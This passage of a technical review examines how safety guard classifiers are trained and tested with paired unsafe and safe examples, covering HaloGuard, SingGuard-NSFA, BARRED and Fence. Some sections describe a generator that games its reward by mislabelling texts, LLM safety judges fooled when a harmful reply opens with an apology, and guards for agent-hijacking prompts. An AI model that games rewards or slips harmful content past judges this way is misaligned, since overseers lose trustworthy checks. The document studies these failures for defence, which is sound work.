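The smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. The best of the eight competing models, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0% with almost nine times as many parameters. The table compares HaloGuard with the highest competing score on each benchmark. The last column shows whether the developers list the benchmark's training portion among the outside prompts they used as style references or hard examples.

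| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best competitor | Listed as a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7% | 87.4% | 81.0% | No |
| Aegis | 86.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9% | 89.2% | 86.8% | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5% | 84.5% | 75.6% | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| HarmBench | 98.7% | 99.2% | 100% | No |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9% | 96.2% | 88.9% | Yes |

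HaloGuard's largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Its developers used training prompts from both and kept the test portions out, which is normal practice, but some of the lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks' style. Familiarity can't explain all of it, since the 4B model also leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI Moderation, which isn't among the listed sources.

HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, as Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, a study from Apple. A guard that flagged everything would therefore get an F1 of 100%, so HarmBench can't show whether the benign twins reduced false positives.

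The false positive rate of 4.3% also depends heavily on the test. In a table of results by language, the 0.8B model flags 22.1% of safe English prompts, although the accompanying text gives the English rate as 4.3%. The table's figures appear to come from PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, because weighting each language group by its number of languages in that benchmark reproduces the table's overall rate of 23.9%. If so, the model flags safe English prompts about five times as often on PolyGuardPrompts as on the test behind the 4.3% rate. For the 4B model, the developers report English rates of 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

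The false positive rates were much higher in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where the 0.8B model flagged 68.5% and 62.7% of safe prompts. The developers attribute this to a shortage of harmful training examples in these languages. But by their own figures, harmful prompts made up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, the Arabic-script data and the European data, where false positive rates were between 16% and 23%. More than half of the Indic training data consisted of safe prompts close to a forbidden subject, including translated twins, so supplying such prompts in a language was not enough to prevent false positives in it.

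HaloGuard differs from its competitors in its base model, written policy, dataset size, disguised prompts and translations, as well as in its pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. Without an ablation, the scores don't show that the pairs caused the gain. A direct test would replace the safe prompts in the pairs with the same number of unpaired safe prompts on the same subjects and change nothing else. Training the 0.8B model took eight hours on two graphics processors, so the developers could probably run this test.

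### When the benchmark is wrong

Public benchmarks contain wrong labels, which makes small differences between guards hard to interpret. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their model disagreed with a benchmark and judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, the prompt "Write a plan for world domination" had been labelled harmful. They judged that 77% of the prompts HaloGuard had passed despite a harmful label were safe, but only 3% of those it had flagged despite a safe label were harmful. After the corrections, the 0.8B model's F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%, and the share of unsafe prompts it missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

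The corrected scores are too favourable because the review covered only disagreements between the guard and the benchmark's labels. Suppose a benchmark wrongly labels 100 harmless prompts as harmful and the guard flags 60 of them. Those 60 false alarms count as successes, so the review skips them. It finds only the other 40, and correcting their labels raises the guard's score. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound, but that doesn't follow when the unreviewed errors all favour the guard.

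The reviewers also applied HaloGuard's policy, which the competing guards were not trained on. The published comparison with those guards uses uncorrected scores. Some of the disputed labels depend more on policy than on fact. For example, one benchmark labeled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, and a company could reasonably decide either way. A fairer review would take a random sample of prompts, hide every guard's answer from the reviewers, and rescore all the guards on the new labels.

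### Pairs for AI agents

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a report from Ant Group, applies pairs to agents, language models that can run code, manage files and use other software. Its four guard models have between 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters and check for threats such as stolen passwords, destructive commands and instructions that hijack the agent. Unlike HaloGuard, they screen responses as well as requests. But they classify each text alone, so they could not detect whether "I think so" endorses something harmful. Abusive language is also outside their scope.

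The team had 74 open language models write pairs of texts for 185 kinds of risk. Each pair has a risky text and a benign one that shares its surface features. Another model then labelled every text, and the team discarded any whose new label differed from the intended one. A larger model repeated the check at the end. This is a sensible defence against failed label flips, but the checks treat risky and benign texts separately, so one member of a pair can stay in the training data after the other is discarded.

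The 9B model reached an F1 of 97.0% on the team's own test of user requests, compared with 84.8% for the best competitor. The team generated the test with much the same process as the training data, but with different instructions. Seven models voted on its labels, including two that had also labelled the training data. The test covered 133 languages, but several competitors supported only English. Many competitors were content-safety guards, and the test included threats their developers had not targeted. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scored 64.3% on this test but averaged 86.2% on the benchmarks in HaloGuard's comparison, so a guard's apparent strength can depend on who chose the test.

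The 9B model's lead shrank from 12.2 points on the team's own test to 6.6 on a test adapted from five outside datasets. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of the safe texts in the team's test but 33% of those in the outside one. The same calculation gives 39% for WildGuard, an older guard, on the outside test, so that test's safe texts may be unusually hard or wrongly labelled. Still, the increase suggests that training on generated hard examples helps a guard most on examples generated the same way.

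None of the three ablations removes the pairs. One compares two rounds of data generation, both of which used pairs. On user requests, the 0.8B model reached an F1 of 94.6% when trained on one round, 93.2% on the other, and 94.9% on both together, which was about twice as much data. Another ablation adds a small classifier for ordinary content safety to the finished model. In the third, the team trained small classifiers for agent threats on top of Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, without changing the guard. This combination outscored every competitor on all three of the team's tests. That suggests the training data accounts for much of SingGuard-NSFA's lead, but the data combined pairs with many writers, repeated label checks and translations.

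### Hard examples without pairs

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) provides better evidence about label errors than about pairing. Its method trains a guard to enforce one rule, such as never revealing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. It picks a label and a scenario, then asks a language model for an example that barely qualifies for that label. The examples are not paired with examples of the opposite label. Two of the rules apply to whole conversations, so for those rules the guard sees a reply in context, unlike HaloGuard and SingGuard-NSFA.

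Before an example enters the training data, one copy of the language model generates an argument for the example's label and two other copies act as judges. Unless both judges accept the label within two rounds, the writer revises the example using their objections.

One rule concerned users who repeat the same message three times, and the writer had to produce a conversation that complied with it. It wrote three questions about how adding or removing parts of a combined bet would affect the payout. A judge objected that these were three versions of one question, so the writer dropped the second and added one at the end about cashing out early. Otherwise, a dubious example could have entered the training data as a clear case of compliance.

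In the ablation, a guard trained on debated examples was 85% accurate on test data from outside the generation process. One trained on unchecked examples was 58% accurate, and one trained on examples that a single model had criticised and revised alone was 53% accurate. Mazza and Levi had balanced the labels, so the last two did little better than guessing. The results show that hard examples help little when many of their labels are wrong, which fits what Sen and colleagues found about failed label flips. The debate both filters and rewrites examples, and the ablation doesn't show which matters more.

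A second ablation varied the number of scenarios used to generate the data. Accuracy rose as the scenarios became more varied, but the gains shrank as the number of scenarios grew. Joshi and He had seen the same benefit from variety in human edits.

### Letting the classifier steer the writer

Another way to get hard examples is to reward a language model for writing texts that the classifier gets wrong. Deng, Yang and colleagues formalise this idea in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), a paper for the 2026 AISTATS conference. A shortage of safe texts on sensitive subjects motivates their work, as it does the editing research. In their method, a generator and a classifier improve in response to each other, and they prove that this process converges to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone.

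An equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the generated labels are right, so experiments are still needed to test whether the data is useful. Deng and colleagues report that their DuoGuard model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by over 10% in average F1 across four languages. They also trained three small base models on the generated data. Within each language, the choice of base model changed average F1 by at most 3.1 points, so the data is useful to more than one model. That comparison can't show how much the safe but sensitive examples contributed, and F1 doesn't measure how many false alarms they prevented.

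Ilin and colleagues found out how such a reward can go wrong. They trained a 300-million-parameter classifier and measured its loss (−log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the example's label) on each training example. They set aside the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable mistakes, then trained a larger language model to write more examples like the remaining ones with above-average loss. Next, they rewarded that generator directly with the classifier's loss.

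The generator soon began writing unsafe texts when it was supposed to write safe ones, and vice versa, because mislabelled texts received higher rewards and were far easier to write than subtle ones. For example, if a harmless but delicate request gets a 40% probability of being safe, its loss is 0.92. An openly dangerous request labelled "safe" might get a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9, which makes the reward more than four times as high.

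These are the classifier's results on ToxicChat after further training on 10,000 examples from each version of the generator. The last column summarises precision and recall across all thresholds for flagging a prompt.

| Source of the extra examples | F1 | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Generator trained on hard examples | 57.2% | 78.3% |
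| Generator also rewarded with the classifier's loss | 56.6% | 77.6% |
| Generator rewarded for a second round | 47.0% | 69.4% |

On ToxicChat, ordinary training on hard examples made the classifier better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones but lowered its F1, probably because the old threshold no longer suited its scores. F1 rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points on three other benchmarks. The reward made both ranking and F1 worse on ToxicChat, especially in the second round.

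In the study's other ablations, careful selection again worked better than volume. Training on a million generated examples gave an F1 of about 55% on ToxicChat. Keeping only those that resembled real prompts from ToxicChat's validation data raised it to 77%. That selection also made the training data more like the benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to other users. None of the ablations involves pairs, because the method doesn't create any.

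### What working systems add

These projects provide limited evidence about pairs, but they reveal problems that would not arise in an experiment on 1,700 film reviews. A writer can always reverse the opinion in a film review. HaloGuard's developers, however, found no obvious benign counterpart to a broad category such as "violence" and could define one only after dividing the category into narrow requests, such as choosing an accelerant. Anyone who wants pairs for every kind of harm may therefore have to write a very detailed policy first.

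Large-scale training and testing also expose failures that an average would hide. Testing only in English would have missed HaloGuard's false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, and editing a few hundred texts by hand would not have revealed that a generator can earn rewards by mislabelling texts. A working guard also has to be fast enough to screen every message. SingGuard-NSFA's quick mode takes about 50 milliseconds per text. Its mode with written reasoning takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, so the team recommends it for later review.

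Astroware and Ant Group have released their models, so outsiders can measure false positive rates on prompts the developers did not choose. Such tests could show how well the guards work, but someone would still have to train a guard without the pairs to measure what they contributed.

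## Tests for artefacts in edited data

An editor who makes an unsafe turn safe usually changes other things about it too, and a classifier can learn to rely on those changes. These are the main artefacts to look for:

| Artefact | How it gets into the data | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Deleting an insult shortens a turn, while a language model's rewrite often lengthens it | Turns of a certain length are safe |
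| Politeness and hedging | Editors soften criticism with openings such as "I understand, but" | A polite opening makes any turn safe |
| Refusal phrases | A language model refuses to write or translate a text, and the refusal takes its place | Refusals have whatever label the missing text had |
| Clean grammar | Rewriting removes slang and spelling mistakes | Slang is unsafe |
| Missing identity terms | Editors make a hostile remark harmless by removing the group it targets | Any mention of the group is unsafe |
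| Language | Developers translate the examples of only one label | The language itself is safe or unsafe |

### How an apology becomes a shortcut

Suppose a classifier looks at whether a turn contains an insult, whether it is on a suspect topic and whether it opens with an apology. As in the earlier three-feature example, each feature is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and a positive score means unsafe. Every unsafe turn in the training data is an insult on the suspect topic, without an apology. Every safe turn is an edit that removes the insult, keeps the topic and adds "I'm sorry, but". The weights have to satisfy two equations:

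insult + topic − opening = 1

−insult + topic + opening = −1

Adding the equations gives the topic a weight of 0, which is what the edits were meant to achieve. Subtracting them gives insult − opening = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the smallest-norm choice splits the work equally, with +1/2 for the insult and −1/2 for the opening. These are the resulting scores:

| Turn | Correct label | Score |
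|---|---|---|
| Insult, no apology | Unsafe | +1 |
| Insult with an apology | Unsafe | 0 |
| No insult, with an apology | Safe | −1 |
| No insult, no apology | Safe | 0 |

The classifier's predictions are confident for the two kinds of turn in its training data but favour neither label for the other two. A test set from the same editor would contain only the two kinds in the training data, so the classifier would get a perfect score on it.

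Now add natural safe turns on another topic, such as small talk about hobbies, without the opening. They contribute a third equation:

−insult − topic − opening = −1

The only weights that satisfy all three equations are 1 for the insult and 0 for everything else, so an insult with an apology now scores +1. This result requires the edits as well as the small talk, because the small talk alone would leave the insult and the topic with a weight of 1/2 each.

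The developer's choice of natural turns also matters. If the classifier can add a constant to its score, and the constant counts as one more weight, adding small talk leaves the opening with a weight of −1/4, so an apologetic insult on a new topic again scores 0. Adding natural safe turns on the suspect topic, such as civil replies from heated conversations, brings the opening's weight to 0 with or without the constant. These turns are therefore the better choice, but they are harder to find.

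### False alarms about identity groups

Missing identity terms measurably harm classifier performance. In a 2022 study, Sen and colleagues trained BERT classifiers either on original posts alone or on a mix of originals and human edits. They tested the classifiers on unedited posts from outside sources that contained gendered words (for sexism) or identity terms (for hate speech), and on HateCheck, whose 3,728 cases include many harmless mentions of identity groups. The table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless posts and missed harmful ones.

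| Test | False positives: originals | False positives: with edits | Missed: originals | Missed: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, outside posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, outside posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

The edits raised the false positive rate in three of the four tests. A simpler classifier based on word counts had more false positives in all four. But the edits reduced the number of missed posts in every test and raised macro F1, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have seen an improvement.

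Some of the extra false alarms may arise because the classifier trained with edits flags more posts in general. The published rates imply that it flagged 53% of the outside posts with gendered words, against 27% for the other classifier. Its precision was only slightly lower, at about 67% against 72%. Raising its threshold might have removed many of the false alarms, but it would also have missed more sexism. With only one pair of error rates per classifier, the results can't separate the effect of a shortcut from that of a shifted threshold.

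On HateCheck, the hate speech classifier trained with edits stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the edits that changed emotional words, which made up 55% of the hate speech edits. From those edits, it would have learned that hostility towards a group matters more than naming the group.

Edits that make harmless text hateful can also strengthen the association between identity words and the hateful label. In the 2023 experiment with ChatGPT and other editors, Sen and colleagues found that a classifier could label hateful edits more easily when the editor had added an identity word. They warn that this could increase false alarms on text about the groups those words name.

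### What translation and generation left behind

An early version of HaloGuard's classifier marked the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe, with almost complete confidence. Its developers had translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier had learned to associate non-Latin script with harm. They then translated the benign counterparts as well.

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls this fix partial, but it seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the 0.8B model now flags safe prompts about as often as in English. The model still flags them much more often in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. If those rates come from PolyGuardPrompts, they cover only Hindi in the first group and Thai in the second, and not the other 12 languages in those groups that the developers trained on.

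Refusals can also enter the data mistaken for translations. When the developers asked a language model to translate a prompt into Swahili, it refused in Swahili. Their filter searched for English refusal phrases, so the refusal entered the data with a harmless label. The developers now compare the embedding of each translation with those of 16 standard refusals in several languages and discard the translation if its similarity to any of them exceeds 0.72. In their trials, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold leaves a margin on both sides.

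The language models also tended to write prompts about one length category longer than the developers had requested. The developers compensated by requesting shorter prompts more often and protecting very short ones from expansion. Translation also changed the tone, turning slang into formal prose. To prevent this, the translating model has to name the tone of the original before it translates. These changes in length and tone become artefacts only if they affect one label more than the other, but that is easy to overlook when developers use different generation prompts for the harmful and harmless texts.

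One quality check nearly created an artefact. A language model compared translated harmful prompts with the English originals and rejected any that had softened the request. Harmless translations skipped this check. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review and the refusal detector had found accurate. If the developers had kept the check, it would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic prompts but none of the harmless ones, making Amharic a sign of safety. They turned it off for Amharic and other African languages where the checking model was unreliable.

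### Apologies that mislead judges

The apology example has a counterpart in language models that judge safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 such judges two copies of the same chatbot reply, one with an added apology. In their illustration, a user asks for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered reply opens with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but then provides the tweets. Since the copies are equally harmful, a reliable judge should call every comparison a tie.

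Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy. Their net preference for it (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) ranged from 39 to 97 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's was the highest. Command R Plus was almost neutral, while the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points. The effect was weaker in realistic comparisons between replies from two different chatbots, where adding an apology to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

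The test with identical copies exaggerates the practical danger, because the apology is the only difference between the copies. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more reliable. Still, these were general-purpose models that had not been trained on a small set of safe edits. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the bias to the common practice of refusing unsafe requests with an apology, which links apologies to safety in much of the text such models learn from.

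Some plausible artefacts did not have this effect. Most judges had no preference on length or preferred the shorter copy, and a closing offer of further help usually made little difference. Each suspected artefact therefore needs its own test. Measuring agreement with human ratings cannot replace these tests, because judges that agreed more with people were not consistently harder to mislead.

This bias could hide the same artefact in a generator. Ung and colleagues' chatbot learned to apologise too often because of a difference between its two training sets. A chatbot trained on apologetic safe versions might learn to apologise and then give the harmful answer, and a biased judge could count that as progress.

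A developer can test a generator by listing the most common openings of the safe replies in its training data, then counting how often the generator uses them when answering two sets of messages, one hostile and one harmless but on sensitive subjects. Each opening should be about as common as in natural human replies to the same messages. A person should also read the rest of each reply, because the count doesn't measure whether it is safe or useful. This test finds fixed phrases more easily than general habits such as hedging, which can take many forms.

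### Looking for artefacts before training

A classifier that sees only surface features can reveal artefacts before anyone trains the real model. The procedure has four steps:

1. List features that should not decide whether a turn is safe, such as its length, its first few words, its language, and whether it contains slang or an identity term.
2. Record these features for every turn and remove the text itself.
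3. Train a small classifier to predict the safety label from the features alone.
4. Compare its accuracy on held-out turns with that of always guessing the more common label, then repeat with one feature at a time to find the source of any advantage.

In the apology example, a classifier that saw only the opening would be 100% accurate. Kaushik and colleagues used the same idea when they trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair.

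The test covers only features that somebody thought to list. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to widen the search. The model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false rule that a program can check on any text, such as whether a turn begins with "sorry". A developer can then count how often each rule is true for safe and unsafe turns. The rules work less well for patterns that a short program can't express, such as a faintly condescending tone.

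Accuracy can also fail to reveal an artefact that the test does include. In HaloGuard's data, 45% of the English prompts are harmful, compared with 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the language carries some information about the label. But most prompts in every language group are safe, so a classifier given only the language would always predict "safe" and be no more accurate than one given no input. Comparing the predicted probabilities would reveal the difference.

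### Telling edited text from natural text

A discriminator is a model that tries to tell edited or synthetic text from natural text. If it succeeds, editing has left artefacts, but they may not predict the safety label. In Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews, for example, the artefacts didn't predict whether a review was positive or negative, because workers had edited reviews in both directions.

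In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used a discriminator to improve synthetic data as they generated it. They were building guards for two internal financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. One language model wrote unsafe queries, starting from examples of real safe ones. The discriminator, another language model, received a real query and a synthetic one and had to identify which was which and explain its choice. A third model used the explanations to revise the first model's instructions, keeping the features that had fooled the discriminator and removing those that had revealed the text was synthetic.

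This produced better guards than a single pass through the writer. The test sets contained only real queries that people had labelled, so a guard could not do well by recognising synthetic text:

| Guard's task | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, with discriminator | Accuracy, single pass | Accuracy, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect off-topic queries | 0.45 | 0.66 | 73% | 76% |
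| Detect attempts to hijack the chatbot | 0.86 | 0.92 | 92% | 95% |

The off-topic test had only 200 queries, 154 of them safe, so a guard that flagged nothing would have been 77% accurate. The gain in macro F1 is therefore more meaningful than either accuracy figure. The results suggest that the discriminator's feedback helped, but it may have improved the queries in ways other than removing artefacts.

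The project also shows that a discriminator can fail by judging harm instead of style. All the synthetic queries were unsafe and all the real ones were safe, so the discriminator could identify the synthetic query by looking for harm. When Lakara and colleagues tried to improve the discriminator's instructions along with the writer's, the instructions soon described real data as safe and synthetic data as harmful, so the researchers went back to a fixed set.

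Because the edited turns are all safe, a classifier may learn to treat marks of editing as signs of safety. To test for such marks, a discriminator should be trained to tell edited safe turns from natural safe turns. Accuracy near 50% would be reassuring, while higher accuracy calls for a closer look at the words the discriminator relied on. It may be picking up differences in subject rather than editing, since edited turns usually come from angrier conversations than natural ones. Choosing natural turns from similar conversations reduces this problem. Even when accuracy is near 50%, a stronger safety classifier might find marks that the discriminator missed.

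### Scoring whole pairs

Contrast sets test whether a trained classifier still predicts the correct label after small but meaningful edits to an example. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts edit test examples from 10 datasets, usually reversing their labels. Models performed up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the original tests. A set of about 1,000 examples took roughly a week of one person's work, although the time varied a lot.

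A classifier passes a contrast set only if it labels every text in the set correctly. If each set is a pair of an unsafe turn and its safe version, a classifier that flags everything labels half the turns correctly but passes none of the pairs. A classifier that judges only by topic gets the same result, because both turns in a pair have the same topic.

The share of pairs a classifier passes depends on its overall accuracy, and *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) proposes comparing that share with the range possible at that accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of the turns in 100 pairs correctly, which leaves 40 errors. It passes 60 pairs if each error falls in a different pair, and 80 if the errors come two to a pair. In a pair with one error, the classifier gave both turns the same label despite the edit. A result near 60 therefore suggests that it is relying on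 features the two turns share.

A classifier can pass the test and still rely on an artefact if the test pairs contain the same artefact as the training pairs. The classifier in the apology example would pass every test pair made by the editor that produced its training pairs. Gardner and colleagues advise against training on contrast sets built in the same way as the test sets, because models could learn new shortcuts from them. They also recommend that experts make the changes without consulting a model, because doing so could bias the set towards that model's weaknesses.

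A better test for the apology varies it independently of the insult. Starting from one insult, an editor would write all four combinations in the table of scores, with and without the insult and with and without an apology. A classifier passes only if its output changes with the insult but not with the apology. The classifier trained on edits alone can't pass, because it scores 0 on two of the four combinations.

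Pairs with the same label can also test for false alarms about identity groups. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) used Google's LaMDA language model to rewrite internet comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment about religious dress, the model changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. A toxicity classifier should give both versions the same label, so different labels suggest that it is reacting to the group. The model can also replace indirect references, so this test can find problems that a list of identity words would miss.

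The rewrites for this test need as much care as training data. Fryer and colleagues asked raters whether each rewrite was fluent, whether any reference to the group remained, whether the label should stay the same and how much of the original meaning it kept. They removed references to groups but never added them, to reduce the risk of generating abuse. The test therefore covers only comments that already mention a group, and misses harmless ones that would look suspicious only if a reference to a group were added.

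A contrast set can reveal a weakness in a classifier, but it can't prove that the classifier is reliable. Gardner and colleagues describe their sets as having only negative predictive power, because nobody can write every possible variation of a text. A classifier that passes may still fail on changes the set doesn't include.

### Testing on natural turns

The most direct check is testing the classifier on unedited turns from the service where it will run. People should label these turns without seeing the classifier's predictions, and the developer should report error rates separately for each language, for turns that mention identity groups, and for turns with any opening that was common in the edits. A shortcut that helped the classifier on edited data won't help it here unless the unedited turns happen to contain the same pattern.

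A test on natural turns can be too small to find a rare failure. If 1% of turns are unsafe and 2% of those begin with an apology, a sample of 10,000 turns will contain about two unsafe turns that begin with an apology. A contrast set can include hundreds. Contrast sets are better for finding out why the classifier is wrong, but natural turns give a better estimate of how often it will be wrong in use.

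### Keeping a pair together

When developers split their data into training and test sets at random, an unsafe turn can end up in one set and its safe version in the other. HaloGuard's developers prevent this by keeping everything derived from one prompt in the same set, including its benign twin, disguised copies and translations. A program assigns each of these groups to a set, and the same settings always produce the same split.

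Splitting a family between the training and test data can raise or lower the test score. If a classifier has memorised a harmful prompt, it will correctly label a translation of that prompt, which raises the score, but mislabel the prompt's benign twin, which lowers it. The developers' rule removes both effects, so the score better reflects how the classifier handles unfamiliar prompts.

The rule doesn't remove artefacts, because the same editors or language models still wrote both parts. Holding out everything from one editor is a stricter test. If accuracy drops on that editor's turns, the classifier may have learned the other editors' habits. But editors who all followed the same instructions, or language models that are similar, may share habits that this test can't reveal.

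### Ways to remove an artefact

Applying the same rewriting to both safe and unsafe examples breaks the link between the rewriting and the label. In the apology example, adding "I'm sorry, but" to some of the insults while keeping their unsafe label brings the opening's weight to 0. HaloGuard's developers likewise disguise both harmful and benign prompts with role-play stories, code formatting and encodings. Their experience with Chinese is the best evidence that imbalance does harm and that balancing helps, although they changed much else between versions. Unsafe examples must stay harmful after rewriting, which is difficult when a language model does the rewriting, because it tends to soften the text.

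Natural safe turns help if they contain the features that the edits removed or lack the features that the edits added. In Sen and colleagues' 2022 sexism data, half of the non-sexist training examples were natural posts, but false positives still rose from 16% to 37% on the outside posts. The edits had removed gendered words, so the dataset needed natural safe posts that contained them. Adding more natural posts without those words would not have solved the problem. If the edits add an apologetic opening, the useful natural turns are safe ones without it. HaloGuard's everyday prompts apply the same principle.

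Using several editors makes any one person's habits less common in the data. The benefit seems to come from variety in what the editors change. Sen and colleagues, for example, mixed edits to identity words with other kinds of edits and reduced false alarms. Varied wording alone helps less. If five editors each have a favourite polite opening, those openings still occur only in safe turns, and a large model can learn all five.

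Human checks are good at finding individual mistakes, such as failed label flips, but poor at finding artefacts. A reviewer who reads "I understand, but that plan seems risky" will correctly approve it without noticing that thousands of other safe turns begin the same way. Reviewers can also disagree about individual labels. Two researchers who independently labelled the automatic edits in the 2023 experiment reached a kappa of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

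Reviewers can find more artefacts by looking at sorted data than by reading one text at a time. A list of the most common openings in safe turns, with the number of unsafe turns that share each one, would show within minutes that safe turns often open with an apology. Reviewers could also read the turns that a surface-only classifier labels most confidently, since the artefact is strongest there.
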